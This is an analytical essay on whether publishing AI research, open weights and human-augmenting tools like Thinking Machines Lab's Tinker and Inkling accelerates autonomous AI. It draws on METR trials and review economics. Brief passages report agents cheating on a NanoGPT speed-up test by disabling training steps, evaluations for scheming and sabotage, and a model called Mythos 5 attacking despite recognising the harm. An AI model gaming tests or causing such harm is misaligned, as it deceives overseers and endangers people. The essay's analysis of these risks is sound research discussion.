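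Christiano also thought that agents built from language models were unusually safe, because they work in steps that people can read and judge. Critics replied that developers would get better agents by training them from end to end on complicated tasks, and that these agents would be hard to inspect. Training has largely moved in the direction the critics predicted. R1-Zero's training rewarded the final answer and ignored the steps, and developers now train agents in much the same way. Christiano had also expected agents to become about as useful as people before any serious gaming of rewards appeared, which now looks too optimistic. But the case for publishing measurements does not depend on these predictions, and if agents are harder to inspect, outsiders need information about them more.

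A different objection is that measurements mostly reach people who want AI development to go faster. *2026*, an essay by the leading venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, calls the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cites METR's time horizons as the evidence. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists use the same chart to argue that human-level AI is near, and people worried about safety use it to argue that catastrophe is near. Some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. In a note for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors complained that many readers overstate how precise the figures are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

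Some critics compare the chart to Moore's law, the trend in computer chips that manufacturers came to treat as a schedule. Defenders answer that AI companies already believed in rapid progress and were aiming for AI that improves itself, so the public had more to learn from the chart than the companies did. They also point out that customers don't choose models by time horizon. Nobody has measured how much investment the chart caused, and investors had plenty of other reasons to invest in AI in 2025 and 2026.

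Cottier found that news of what GPT-3 could do sped up other labs more than the details of its training did. Those labs were learning that an approach worked, so the finding conflicts with Christiano's view less than it seems to. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves, and an independent evaluation mostly informs people outside the industry. A lab that reports the abilities of an unreleased model built in a new way tells its rivals much more. OpenAI's charts for o1 were closer to this second case.

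Publishing the test tasks is riskier than publishing the scores. Developers can use automatically graded tests to train agents as well as measure them, since reinforcement learning needs such tasks and graders. METR keeps many of its tasks private, mainly so that developers can't train on them. Evaluators can also report how many models completed a task without naming the models, which gives companies less to compete over.

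Most specialists who answered a funder's 2023 survey sided with Christiano. Of the 30 respondents, who all worked on catastrophic risks from AI, 25 were positive or leaned positive about funding better measurements of language models, and one leaned negative. Many still found the question difficult, and they were judging a funding proposal rather than the effects of any published result.

### Interpretability and alignment research

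Finding out how a neural network performs a task may help people spot dangerous models, but it may also help them build better ones. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* supports this research but urges people to keep findings private if they could significantly advance the frontier. The post proposes sharing those findings within a group of researchers at several organisations who have promised not to use them to make AI more capable.

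*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives an example of interpretability research contributing to a new AI design. Anthropic's researchers had described induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came after it. In 2022 another group used small tests based on this ability to find out why rival designs were worse at language, then built a new kind of layer, H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), that passed the tests. According to the post, this work would probably not speed up AI much, because the design was unlikely to become the best available, but most good interpretability research should still stay unpublished.

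The first judgement has held up fairly well. H3 led to a more successful design, Mamba, and some released models now combine Mamba layers with attention, but the transformer is still dominant. The conclusion about publishing seems too strong, because the evidence for it is one example of modest influence.

Some safety researchers claim more broadly that capability researchers gain more from interpretability than safety researchers do. There are far more capability researchers, they have more money, and it is usually easier to improve a model than to understand it. Suppose a finding is ten times as useful to a safety researcher as to a capability researcher, but fifty capability researchers read it for every safety researcher. Capability work then gains five times as much in total. However, a large field has many other sources of ideas, so one more may change its pace very little, while a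 small field may have no others.

Skeptics of this claim have asked for one major advance in capabilities that depended on interpretability, and H3 is not a strong example. Alignment research has a better example in training from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop and which made chatbots much more useful. Training from human feedback probably contributed more to capabilities because it changes how a model behaves, so a company can put it straight into a product, while someone usually has to invent a use for an interpretability finding.

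Before publishing a safety technique, researchers can partly check whether it would also help build dangerous systems by measuring whether it improves a model's general performance. A method that detects hidden flaws without changing benchmark scores is a good candidate for publication. The check works less well for a basic insight, because the insight's uses come later and other people may find them.

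Keeping such work private also slows safety research, and safety researchers who avoid discussing where AI is heading may be unprepared for it. For most interpretability work, these harms probably outweigh the small acceleration seen so far.

### Which types matter most

Which publications raise the risk most depends on whether the danger comes from the most capable system or from the number of developers who can build a slightly older one.

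| Publication | Likely effect on the frontier | Likely effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a strong model | Small | Very large |
| Training recipes, including tasks and graders | Large if a leading lab publishes its best methods | Large |
| Results showing that a new approach works | Moderate | Moderate |
| Agent software | Small | Moderate |
| Evaluations of models already on sale | Small | Small |
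| Interpretability and alignment findings | Usually small, occasionally large | Usually small |

Publishing a model's weights increases the number of developers who could build dangerous autonomous systems more than any other kind of publication, because it saves them nearly all the cost of pretraining and the original developer can't recall the weights. If the model is already a good agent, the people who download it need very little skill to use it. Publishing weights does little to advance the frontier as long as the leading labs have better models.

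Training recipes are the publications most likely to advance the frontier, but the evidence is indirect. The R1 paper, the best-documented recent case, described something the leading labs could already do. Publishing a method that only one lab knows would probably matter much more.

Published results rank above agent software because rivals can quickly reinvent most of that software. Christiano noted that several people independently thought of making GPT-3 reason step by step within two months of its release, and that people also built similar agent programs several times. Published software still saves newcomers work, but it saves less as AI gets better at writing it. The ranking is uncertain because good agent software immediately helps everyone with access to a model, while a result changes the plans only of those with the resources to act on it.

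Publishing interpretability and alignment findings raises the risk least, because most of them have had little effect on capabilities and some make agents easier to control. Training from human feedback, an alignment technique that made models more capable, is an exception. The ranking would change if researchers understood networks well enough to design better ones directly.

These types of publication also add to one another's risk. Berkeley's $30 experiment needed both DeepSeek's description of the method and a small base model that another company had already released. A published method that is nearly harmless when only three labs have a suitable model can become much more dangerous once someone releases the weights of such a model.

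## What does a lab that publishes openly and aims to augment people release?

Thinking Machines Lab publishes both training methods and model weights, and having both makes it much cheaper to build an agent than having only one. The company also wants people to stay involved in the work AI does. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, it raised $2 billion before releasing a model or product.

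### The founding statement

When it launched, Thinking Machines Lab said that only the top labs know how to train frontier systems, and that this limits public debate about AI and people's ability to use it well. It promised to publish blog posts, papers and code frequently. It also promised to share datasets and model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, for outside alignment researchers to use. It thought sharing its work would improve its own research culture as well.

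Its commitment on autonomy was weaker. It wanted to build systems that work with people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems", which still allows it to build autonomous systems. It also said it was building frontier models in fields such as science and programming, because the most advanced models would bring the largest benefits.

### The argument for keeping people involved

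Thinking Machines Lab gave its reasons in a July 2026 essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The essay starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners fail because the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. Much of that knowledge is also what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully write it down. A shopkeeper uses tacit knowledge when rearranging a display, for example. Thinking Machines argues that one central AI, however intelligent, would have the same problem as the planners, and that AI should therefore go where the knowledge is and work with the people who keep producing it.

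An AI agent can get some of the local knowledge that, in Hayek's argument, a distant planner lacks. An employer can let it read the shop's messages and sales records. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, can also put some of the shopkeeper's know-how into the weights, and Thinking Machines sells a service for this. The company argues that models need continual teaching because people keep generating new knowledge. That is plausible for a restaurant that invents new dishes, but less so for invoice processing, where an employer might fine-tune a model once and then need far fewer staff.

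The essay's main example is Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to its automated production lines in 2014 to build up their skills. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the project, said that people need knowledge and skill "to teach the machine". The case supports the company's view that human knowledge and automation can grow together. But Toyota presumably built some of what the craftsmen learned into the machines.

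Thinking Machines accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant knowledge is hidden. Much AI research is similar. Anyone can write down a goal like "reduce this model's loss", and a computer can score every attempt. Choosing a research direction still takes experience that nobody has written down, but the essay gives little reason to expect that people will stay necessary for the measurable part of the work, which greatly affects how fast the frontier advances.

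The company also objects to time horizons as a target. It expects them to keep rising, but says they measure only what AI can do alone, not what people and AI can do together. In May it had quoted documentation in which another developer reported that a new model's benefits were less clear when people worked with it interactively, partly because some found it too slow. Labs that optimise for long unattended tasks may well produce models like that. But Thinking Machines offers no standard measure to replace the time horizon. It says each organisation must decide for itself whether AI is sharpening its judgement and helping it reach its goals. METR's pilot study, which timed people working with two Claude models, suggests that outsiders can measure at least part of this.

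### Many AIs with different values

The essay applies the same reasoning to values. A few labs decide how the most widely used models behave, and whoever captured one of those labs would gain a great deal of power. Each lab also uses its current flagship model to write training data and score answers for the next one, so the new model inherits the old one's traits. Every customer gets the same character. Thinking Machines would prefer many AIs, trained by different people, that could disagree, compete and learn from one another.

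The company argues that a customer who can only write instructions for a model can change its surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. If instructions could change those habits too, attackers could use them to make a central model misbehave. The company concludes that users need to be able to change the weights.

It is uncertain how different the resulting models would be. If a thousand organisations fine-tune the same base model, their versions will share whatever the fine-tuning leaves unchanged, including any flaws. Bostrom had a similar worry about AI systems built from the same published code. Thinking Machines also does some of what it criticises. It started the later training of its first model with examples generated by other developers' open-weight models, then used the first model to help train a smaller one.

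The company admits that anyone who can deeply reshape a model can also make it harmful. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the useful and harmful sides of technology are so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". It responds by giving people better tools for making these choices and looking for safety methods that do not take ownership away from users.

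### Tinker and the research posts

In October 2025, Thinking Machines launched its first product, Tinker, an online service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Customers had to apply at first, but the service has been open to everyone since December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

The customer writes an ordinary Python program on their own computer, and Tinker does the heavy computation on the company's chips. The `sample` command generates text from the model, and `forward_backward` calculates how to change the weights to reduce the customer's chosen loss. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that switching to a different model, even one with 235 billion parameters, requires changing only one string in the program.

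A customer could use these two commands to train an agent with the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek described in its R1 paper. The customer's program would call `sample` for each action and `forward_backward` once a grader had scored the attempt. The customer still has to supply the tasks, the graders and the machines to run them on, but no longer needs a cluster of AI chips or the engineers to manage one. Tinker's first users included a group at Berkeley, which trained models to use tools over many steps, and the safety organisation Redwood Research, which used it to study how to control untrustworthy AI.

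The company's research posts made this sort of training cheaper. In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at the lab examined LoRA, a method from 2021 that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to them. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. If r is 32, the add-on has about 262,000 numbers to train, 64 times fewer than W.

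Schulman and colleagues found that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning even when r was 1. They attributed this to how little a model learns from each attempt. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers yielded at most about 5.3 million bits, which a small add-on can store. Tinker uses LoRA, which lets many customers share the same chips.

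In October 2025 the lab published a post on *on-policy distillation*, which gives a model much more information per attempt. The smaller model, called the student, writes its own answer, and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. The penalty for a token is

log p(student) − log p(teacher),

where each p is the probability that model gave to the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. A 1,000-token answer therefore produces 1,000 scores instead of one. In the lab's test, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 60% to 70% on the AIME mathematics competition for roughly a ninth to a thirtieth of the estimated cost of ordinary distillation. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, which open weights provide and many closed services hide.

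Neither post described a wholly new method. Alibaba's Qwen team had already reported good results with on-policy distillation that spring. The posts probably saved the leading labs little time, but small teams got careful experiments, recommended settings and a service to run them on.

Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service, does give Thinking Machines Lab some control. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between selling access to a model's answers and releasing its weights. Customers can do more harm with fine-tuning than with answers alone, but the lab can monitor them and cut them off. It loses this control when a customer downloads a fine-tuned open-weight model and runs it elsewhere.

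### Interaction models

The interaction models Thinking Machines announced in May 2026 are its clearest attempt to augment people. Most chatbots wait for the user to finish, then take in nothing new while they answer. The company compares this to settling a serious disagreement by email. Voice products usually add a separate program, much less capable than the model, to guess when the user has stopped talking.

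Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* describes a model that converses without fixed turns. For every 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text it takes in, the model generates 200 milliseconds of output, so it has 50 chances to respond while someone speaks for ten seconds. Usually it outputs silence, but it can interrupt to correct a mistake or translate while the person is still talking. Because the input arrives in pieces of fixed length, the model can also track how much time has passed.

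The software engineer Sean Goedecke pointed out that earlier audio systems already switched between listening and speaking in this way. Thinking Machines cites several of them and says they were smaller models built for speed more than intelligence. Its own model waited 0.40 seconds before taking its turn in conversation, compared with 0.57 seconds for the fastest competitor the company tested. These tests used recordings, so they show how quickly and appropriately the model responds but not whether people get more done with it.

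The interaction model passes difficult work to a second, background model, which reasons, uses tools and carries out longer tasks while the conversation continues. The background model raised the system's score on a test of spoken reasoning from 75.7% to 96.5%. A person can interrupt or redirect the work at any time, which is an advantage over leaving an agent to run overnight. But the background model is itself an agent, and the design doesn't require the person to pay attention to it. In the same post, the company says it is pushing "agentic intelligence to the frontier".

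Only selected partners could use the system during the preview, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company planned a wider release later in the year. It published the design and contributed some of its software for handling the 200-millisecond pieces to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Someone building an autonomous agent would gain little from this unless the agent had to react to a changing scene, as a robot does.

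### Inkling and its successors

On July 15, 2026, Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling, the first model in its Inkling family, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up nearly 500 gigabytes, so running the model requires several AI chips.

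Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says a major goal was for Inkling to serve as the background model in the interaction system. The company therefore trained it to work as an agent, running it in many scaffolds and varying the tools at random so that it would not depend on any particular set. Reinforcement learning took more than 30 million attempts, almost six times as many as for R1-Zero. Anyone who downloads Inkling can run it in their own scaffold without the interaction model or the person who talks to it.

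The company demonstrated this kind of use by asking Inkling to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". A person chose this trivial goal, but Inkling carried out all the steps itself. It planned the training, wrote the examples and the test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights.

The main benchmark table in the launch post lists 24 results for Inkling. Seven are for agentic tasks, and none of the 24 measures how much a person accomplishes with the model's help. The company criticises the field for measuring AI on its own, but it presented its own model in much the same way.

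Inkling also shows how much a new lab can gain from other developers' openness. Much of its design follows DeepSeek-V3, and its training used the Muon optimizer. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese company's open-weight model, to generate some of the examples that started Inkling's later training. The lab went from founding to a competitive open-weight model in 17 months, though it also had experienced staff and a lot of money.

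Inkling probably did little to make the most capable autonomous systems available sooner. Thinking Machines said Inkling was not the strongest model, open or closed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Inkling scored 63.8%, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. A developer who wanted a stronger agent could already have downloaded GLM-5.2. Inkling's advantages were that it could process images and sound and was easy to fine-tune on Tinker.

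The company used a similar comparison to decide whether the release was safe. It tested Inkling itself, fine-tuned it to see how dangerous it could become, and had four outside organisations test it, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a reasonable test for one release, but it can miss a gradual increase. If each new open model made some harmful task 10% easier than the last one did, each increase would look small, but after ten releases the task would be 2.6 times as easy (1.1¹⁰).

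Later models moved further towards autonomous work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a version with about a quarter of Inkling's parameters. The company trained it partly by on-policy distillation from Inkling, continued reinforcement learning on agentic coding for two more weeks, and released the weights on July 30.

Inkling 2 Small followed on November 5. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the model is more capable than the first generation "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work", after training on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. One test was to speed up programs that run on AI chips, a routine part of AI research. With a ten-hour limit, Inkling 2 Small solved 54 of 69 problems on average, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63.

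Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an independent evaluation, found that Inkling 2 Small scored 46% on a test of automated work, up from 5% for Inkling-Small. The new model wrote about four times as much text per task, so some of the gain may have come from using more computation. Artificial Analysis expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released, so developers could already get stronger open-weight models from Chinese companies.

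Thinking Machines first offered Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker and planned to release the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. It had argued in July that releasing models in stages gives society time to build defences. A week is enough to finish some tests but gives software companies very little time to find and fix the flaws a new model might exploit. The short gap matters less for a model that trails others already available than for one at the frontier.

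The smallest model, Inkling 2 Mini, came out with open weights on November 20. According to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model takes up about 20 gigabytes and can run on one workstation, and its intended purposes include agents and tool use.

### The releases compared

| Release | Who can use it | Does the task need a person? | Help for someone building an autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
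| Research posts on training (from September 2025) | Anyone | No | Moderate, mostly for small teams |
| Tinker (October 2025) | Any customer since December 2025 | No | Large for a team with tasks and graders but few chips |
| Interaction models (May 2026) | Selected partners during the preview | Yes for conversation, no for background work | Small |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (July 2026) | Anyone with several AI chips, or through Tinker | No | Large, but stronger open-weight agents existed |
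| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | Tinker customers first, with open weights planned | No | Large, with the same qualification |
| Inkling 2 Mini (November 2026) | Anyone with a good workstation | No | Moderate, since it is cheap to run but less capable |

The interaction model is the only release that needs a person, and it is also the one the fewest people could use. The company's most open releases are general tools that work equally well for augmenting people and for replacing their labour. They also help people who want to make AI safer, as Redwood's use of Tinker shows. They probably affect autonomy mainly by letting more developers train and run a good agent, because the leading labs already had better models and similar methods.

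### Collaboration and the frontier

Murati told WIRED in May 2026 that superintelligent machines will come. The company isn't trying to prevent that, but it wants people to have a say in what the machines do. In an interview the following month, she argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*).

Thinking Machines sees no conflict between collaboration and frontier models. It argues that people need strong tools, and that a model with interaction built in becomes a better collaborator as it becomes more intelligent. If so, augmenting people better requires more capable models, and much of that added capability will also be useful without a person, so research on helping people could also make AI more autonomous. The company says its future models will use more computation at every stage of training. The Information's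 *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the company has discussed raising at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. The company also says that selling customisation gives it a reason to make its customers stronger, but whether it does depends on what those customers want to buy.

Thinking Machines' openness could change as its models improve. Axios notes that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, and that Thinking Machines may decide case by case which weights to release. The company's policy allows this, since it commits the company only to the most open option that the evidence supports. So far it has made these decisions about models behind the frontier, where openness has the fewest downsides. A model that led the field would test both its release policy and its willingness to give competitors its best work.

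Humans&, a start-up whose founders include former Anthropic, xAI and Google staff, has a similar aim. In January 2026 it announced $480 million in funding to build AI that helps people work together instead of replacing them. Thinking Machines focuses on letting people customise a model and talk to it naturally, while Humans& is more interested in groups. It described an early product idea that resembled a messaging app. The research Humans& said it needed included better memory, a better understanding of users, and reinforcement learning on long tasks and with several AI agents. A model needs some of these skills to follow a team's project for months, and it would need many of the same ones to carry out the project alone.

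## Does research on helping people also make AI more autonomous?

Work meant to help people could make AI more autonomous in four ways. It may improve a general model that can also run without a person. Developers may use records of people working with an AI to train later models to do the work alone. Tools for AI researchers may speed up research on agents as well as other AI research. People may stop taking part once the system is reliable enough. There is some evidence for all four, but some kinds of work probably help people much more than they improve unattended agents.

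### From suggesting code to running it

Products for helping programmers turned into agents within about four years. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. Chatbots later wrote longer pieces for programmers to copy and paste. By 2025, products such as Claude Code let the model edit files, run the program and fix whatever failed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code the company's engineers merged stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked autonomously for longer.

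Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished AI tools from agents in the early 2010s. Both work out which action would best serve some goal. The tool then shows the action to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be tools and thought this would be far safer, because programmers could keep choosing an action separate from carrying it out. But someone can easily join the two steps by sending the suggested command to a computer instead of a screen, which is what a scaffold does.

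The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016) that agents would be better than tools even at giving advice. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can restrict itself to answering questions. The best possible agent is therefore at least as good as the best possible tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. An agent can also choose which data to collect, which can let it learn from fewer results. Suppose a model has to find, to within a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a chemical breaks down. It would need on the order of 100 results if someone else picked the test temperatures at random, but only seven if it chose each test itself and halved the range every time.

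Real agents may fall short of the best possible agent because they can waste their actions or do damage with them. A language model also gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on fixed text, without acting. Still, the history of coding assistants fits Gwern's argument, since a model that can run a program finds mistakes it would miss by only reading the code.

Developers also have good reason to build one model for both collaboration and autonomous work. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, for example, can work in the background during a conversation or run without one. But a model built for long unattended tasks may be less useful in interactive work, so it may also be possible to improve collaboration without an equal gain in autonomy.

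### What people teach the systems that help them

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players from records of their games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, and reached positions that never appeared in the human games.

Training from human feedback uses people's judgement in a similar way. A person compares two answers, A and B, and a separate network learns to give each answer a score r such that

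P(the person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the scoring network predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Once the scoring network works, it can grade millions of answers without further human judgments.

Ordinary use produces similar data. The company behind the code editor Cursor reported in September 2025 that it trained its autocomplete on whether users accepted the suggestions. A month earlier, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so it could train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they opted out.

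Developers need such records less for tasks that a computer can grade, as R1-Zero showed, so the records should matter most where success depends on judgement. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, for example to have it checked or revised. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. Their follow-ups recorded some of the tacit knowledge that Thinking Machines expects to keep people necessary. A developer allowed to train on them could teach a model part of that knowledge, although a request for a revision often doesn't explain what an expert would have done instead.

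### How much did human feedback speed up AI?

Paul Christiano had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that the method had hardly accelerated AI, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF before long. His wild guess was that his own work on feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

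A critic in the discussion thought that most of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback and that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The critic put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra money was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic replied that this money was aimed at general AI more directly than most AI investment, and might count for three to five times as much. If so, it would bring advanced AI forward by three to ten weeks.

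Participants also disagreed about whether human feedback made ChatGPT popular. Some credited the free and convenient chat window. Others compared two OpenAI models from 2022. The earlier one learned to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and the later one used reinforcement learning on reviewers' preferences. Christiano considered the difference modest. But both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't show how a model trained without them would have done.

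All these figures are guesses about the pace of AI in general. The method's contribution to autonomy is harder to estimate. People give agents their tasks as written instructions, and human feedback helped teach models to follow instructions, so the method probably contributed something.

### Helping the people who build AI

An assistant for shopkeepers does little for AI research, but one for AI researchers could bring autonomous systems closer even if it never worked alone. It therefore matters how much faster researchers work with its help.

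Early trials had conflicting results. Peng and colleagues found in 2023 that programmers with Copilot wrote a small web server in less than half the time others needed. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers did real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had believed AI was speeding them up.

That result is now out of date because it measured the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again deciding at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

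METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting a task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which would have shown a large gain.

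The pilot study that METR published in November 2026 avoided this problem by giving everyone a Claude model, and people still worked 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one.

Measuring speed can also exaggerate the benefit of AI. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate of how much faster people worked with AI was three times, but the median estimate of how much more valuable their work was ranged from 1.4 to two times, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it was barely worth building. The estimates of value may also be too high. METR examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more, and the two whose public output it could see had both overstated their gains. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from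 coding agents* (2026) also measures time saved, which can overstate the benefit. It estimated that seven METR staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used Claude Code, and treated this as a soft upper bound on their real gain.

Agents working alone contributed much less to AI research, at least until recently. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR estimated how much could be spent on an agent before hiring a person became cheaper. For the best models, this was a few thousand dollars, while people had put about $250,000 of effort into the same problem. The agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. However, METR tested no models as recent as Fable 5.

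At Anthropic, people direct Claude and review its code, and METR credits AI with most of the company's roughly twofold speed-up. Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or three times. The gain for each researcher is also uncertain. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in its engineers' productivity, and some people at METR disagree with what Kwa (2026) inferred from that figure.

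Even at the low end of the estimates, AI that helps people do AI research is the clearest case of augmentation leading to autonomy, because people still take part in the research but the systems they produce need them less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. The trend is short, so it is weak evidence for that date, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

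### When the person slows the work down

Gwern's other argument is that competition pushes people out of the process. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. If a person's part takes half the time, the job can never go more than twice as fast, however good the AI is.

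Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a change to a program and a reviewer takes two hours to check it. Skipping the review would make the job only 1.25 times as fast. Now suppose AI cuts the writing to one hour, but the review takes three hours because the code is unfamiliar. The job takes four hours instead of ten, and skipping the review would make it four times as fast. Skipping the review therefore becomes more tempting as AI gets better at writing code.

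Companies are already seeing such a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar gap between how much code developers write with AI and how much new software they release. Slower reviews give firms a reason to remove the reviewer, even though the extra revisions suggest that the reviewer is still needed.

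A firm may stop having people review an AI's work when the review costs more than it saves. If the AI makes a mistake with probability p, the reviewer catches a fraction d of the mistakes, and each mistake costs c, the review saves p × d × c on average. With p at 10%, d at 80% and c at $1,000, that is $80, so a $50 review is worth doing. If p falls to 2%, the review saves only $16, and the firm would save money by dropping it. Reviewers who rarely do the work themselves may also get worse at spotting mistakes, which lowers d. Where a mistake could be disastrous, c is so large that review stays worthwhile at much lower values of p, at least if the firm bears the cost of the mistake.

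In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, the computer gradually took over choosing moves. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the person picked among them. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The human contribution shrank to preparing openings.

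AI has not reached that point in most office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses in which AI's skill at directing its own experiments doubled every three months from December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Choosing a worthwhile question in political science may be a different skill from choosing the next experiment when a score is available. If so, people would keep their role in choosing such questions longer than their role in AI research.

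### Can collaboration be both faster and safer?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, argue that labs should aim for AI that does research with humans, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people. Labs would create benchmarks and training data for each of these research skills, as they did for coding. Weston and Foerster expect this approach to reach superintelligence sooner and more safely than autonomous self-improvement would.

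They expect it to be faster because AI can't yet do all of the research alone, and people are good at different parts of it. The NanoGPT test supports this for older models. They expect it to be safer because people take part in each step and can correct the direction.

Both claims can be true while a person and an AI together outperform the AI alone. Once they no longer do, as happened in chess, keeping the person slows the work, and a lab has to choose between speed and oversight. Weston and Foerster want humans to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, but they don't propose a way to keep humans involved once humans are the bottleneck. They also accept that success would produce a superintelligence able to improve itself, so their proposal does more to change how people develop such a system than to prevent it.

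"Safer" also depends on the comparison. Collaboration may well be safer than a race to remove people, but it may not be safer than slower research. Suppose superintelligence is T years away, and collaboration makes capability research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast. The amount of safety research finished in time, measured in years at the old pace, is

T × s / c.

Suppose superintelligence would otherwise take ten years, and collaboration doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast. Superintelligence then arrives after five years, with 7.5 years' worth of safety research done instead of ten. Collaboration increases the amount of safety research done by then only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research. Governments, which probably won't speed up much, would have five years instead of ten. Closer human involvement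 might make up for the loss, but that would need evidence.

Weston and Foerster hope that more capable models will also be safer. They suggest, for instance, that people can trick models into breaking their rules because the models don't understand what is happening. Better understanding may fix some of these failures, but in the replays of the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 attacked even though it usually recognised the harm when asked.

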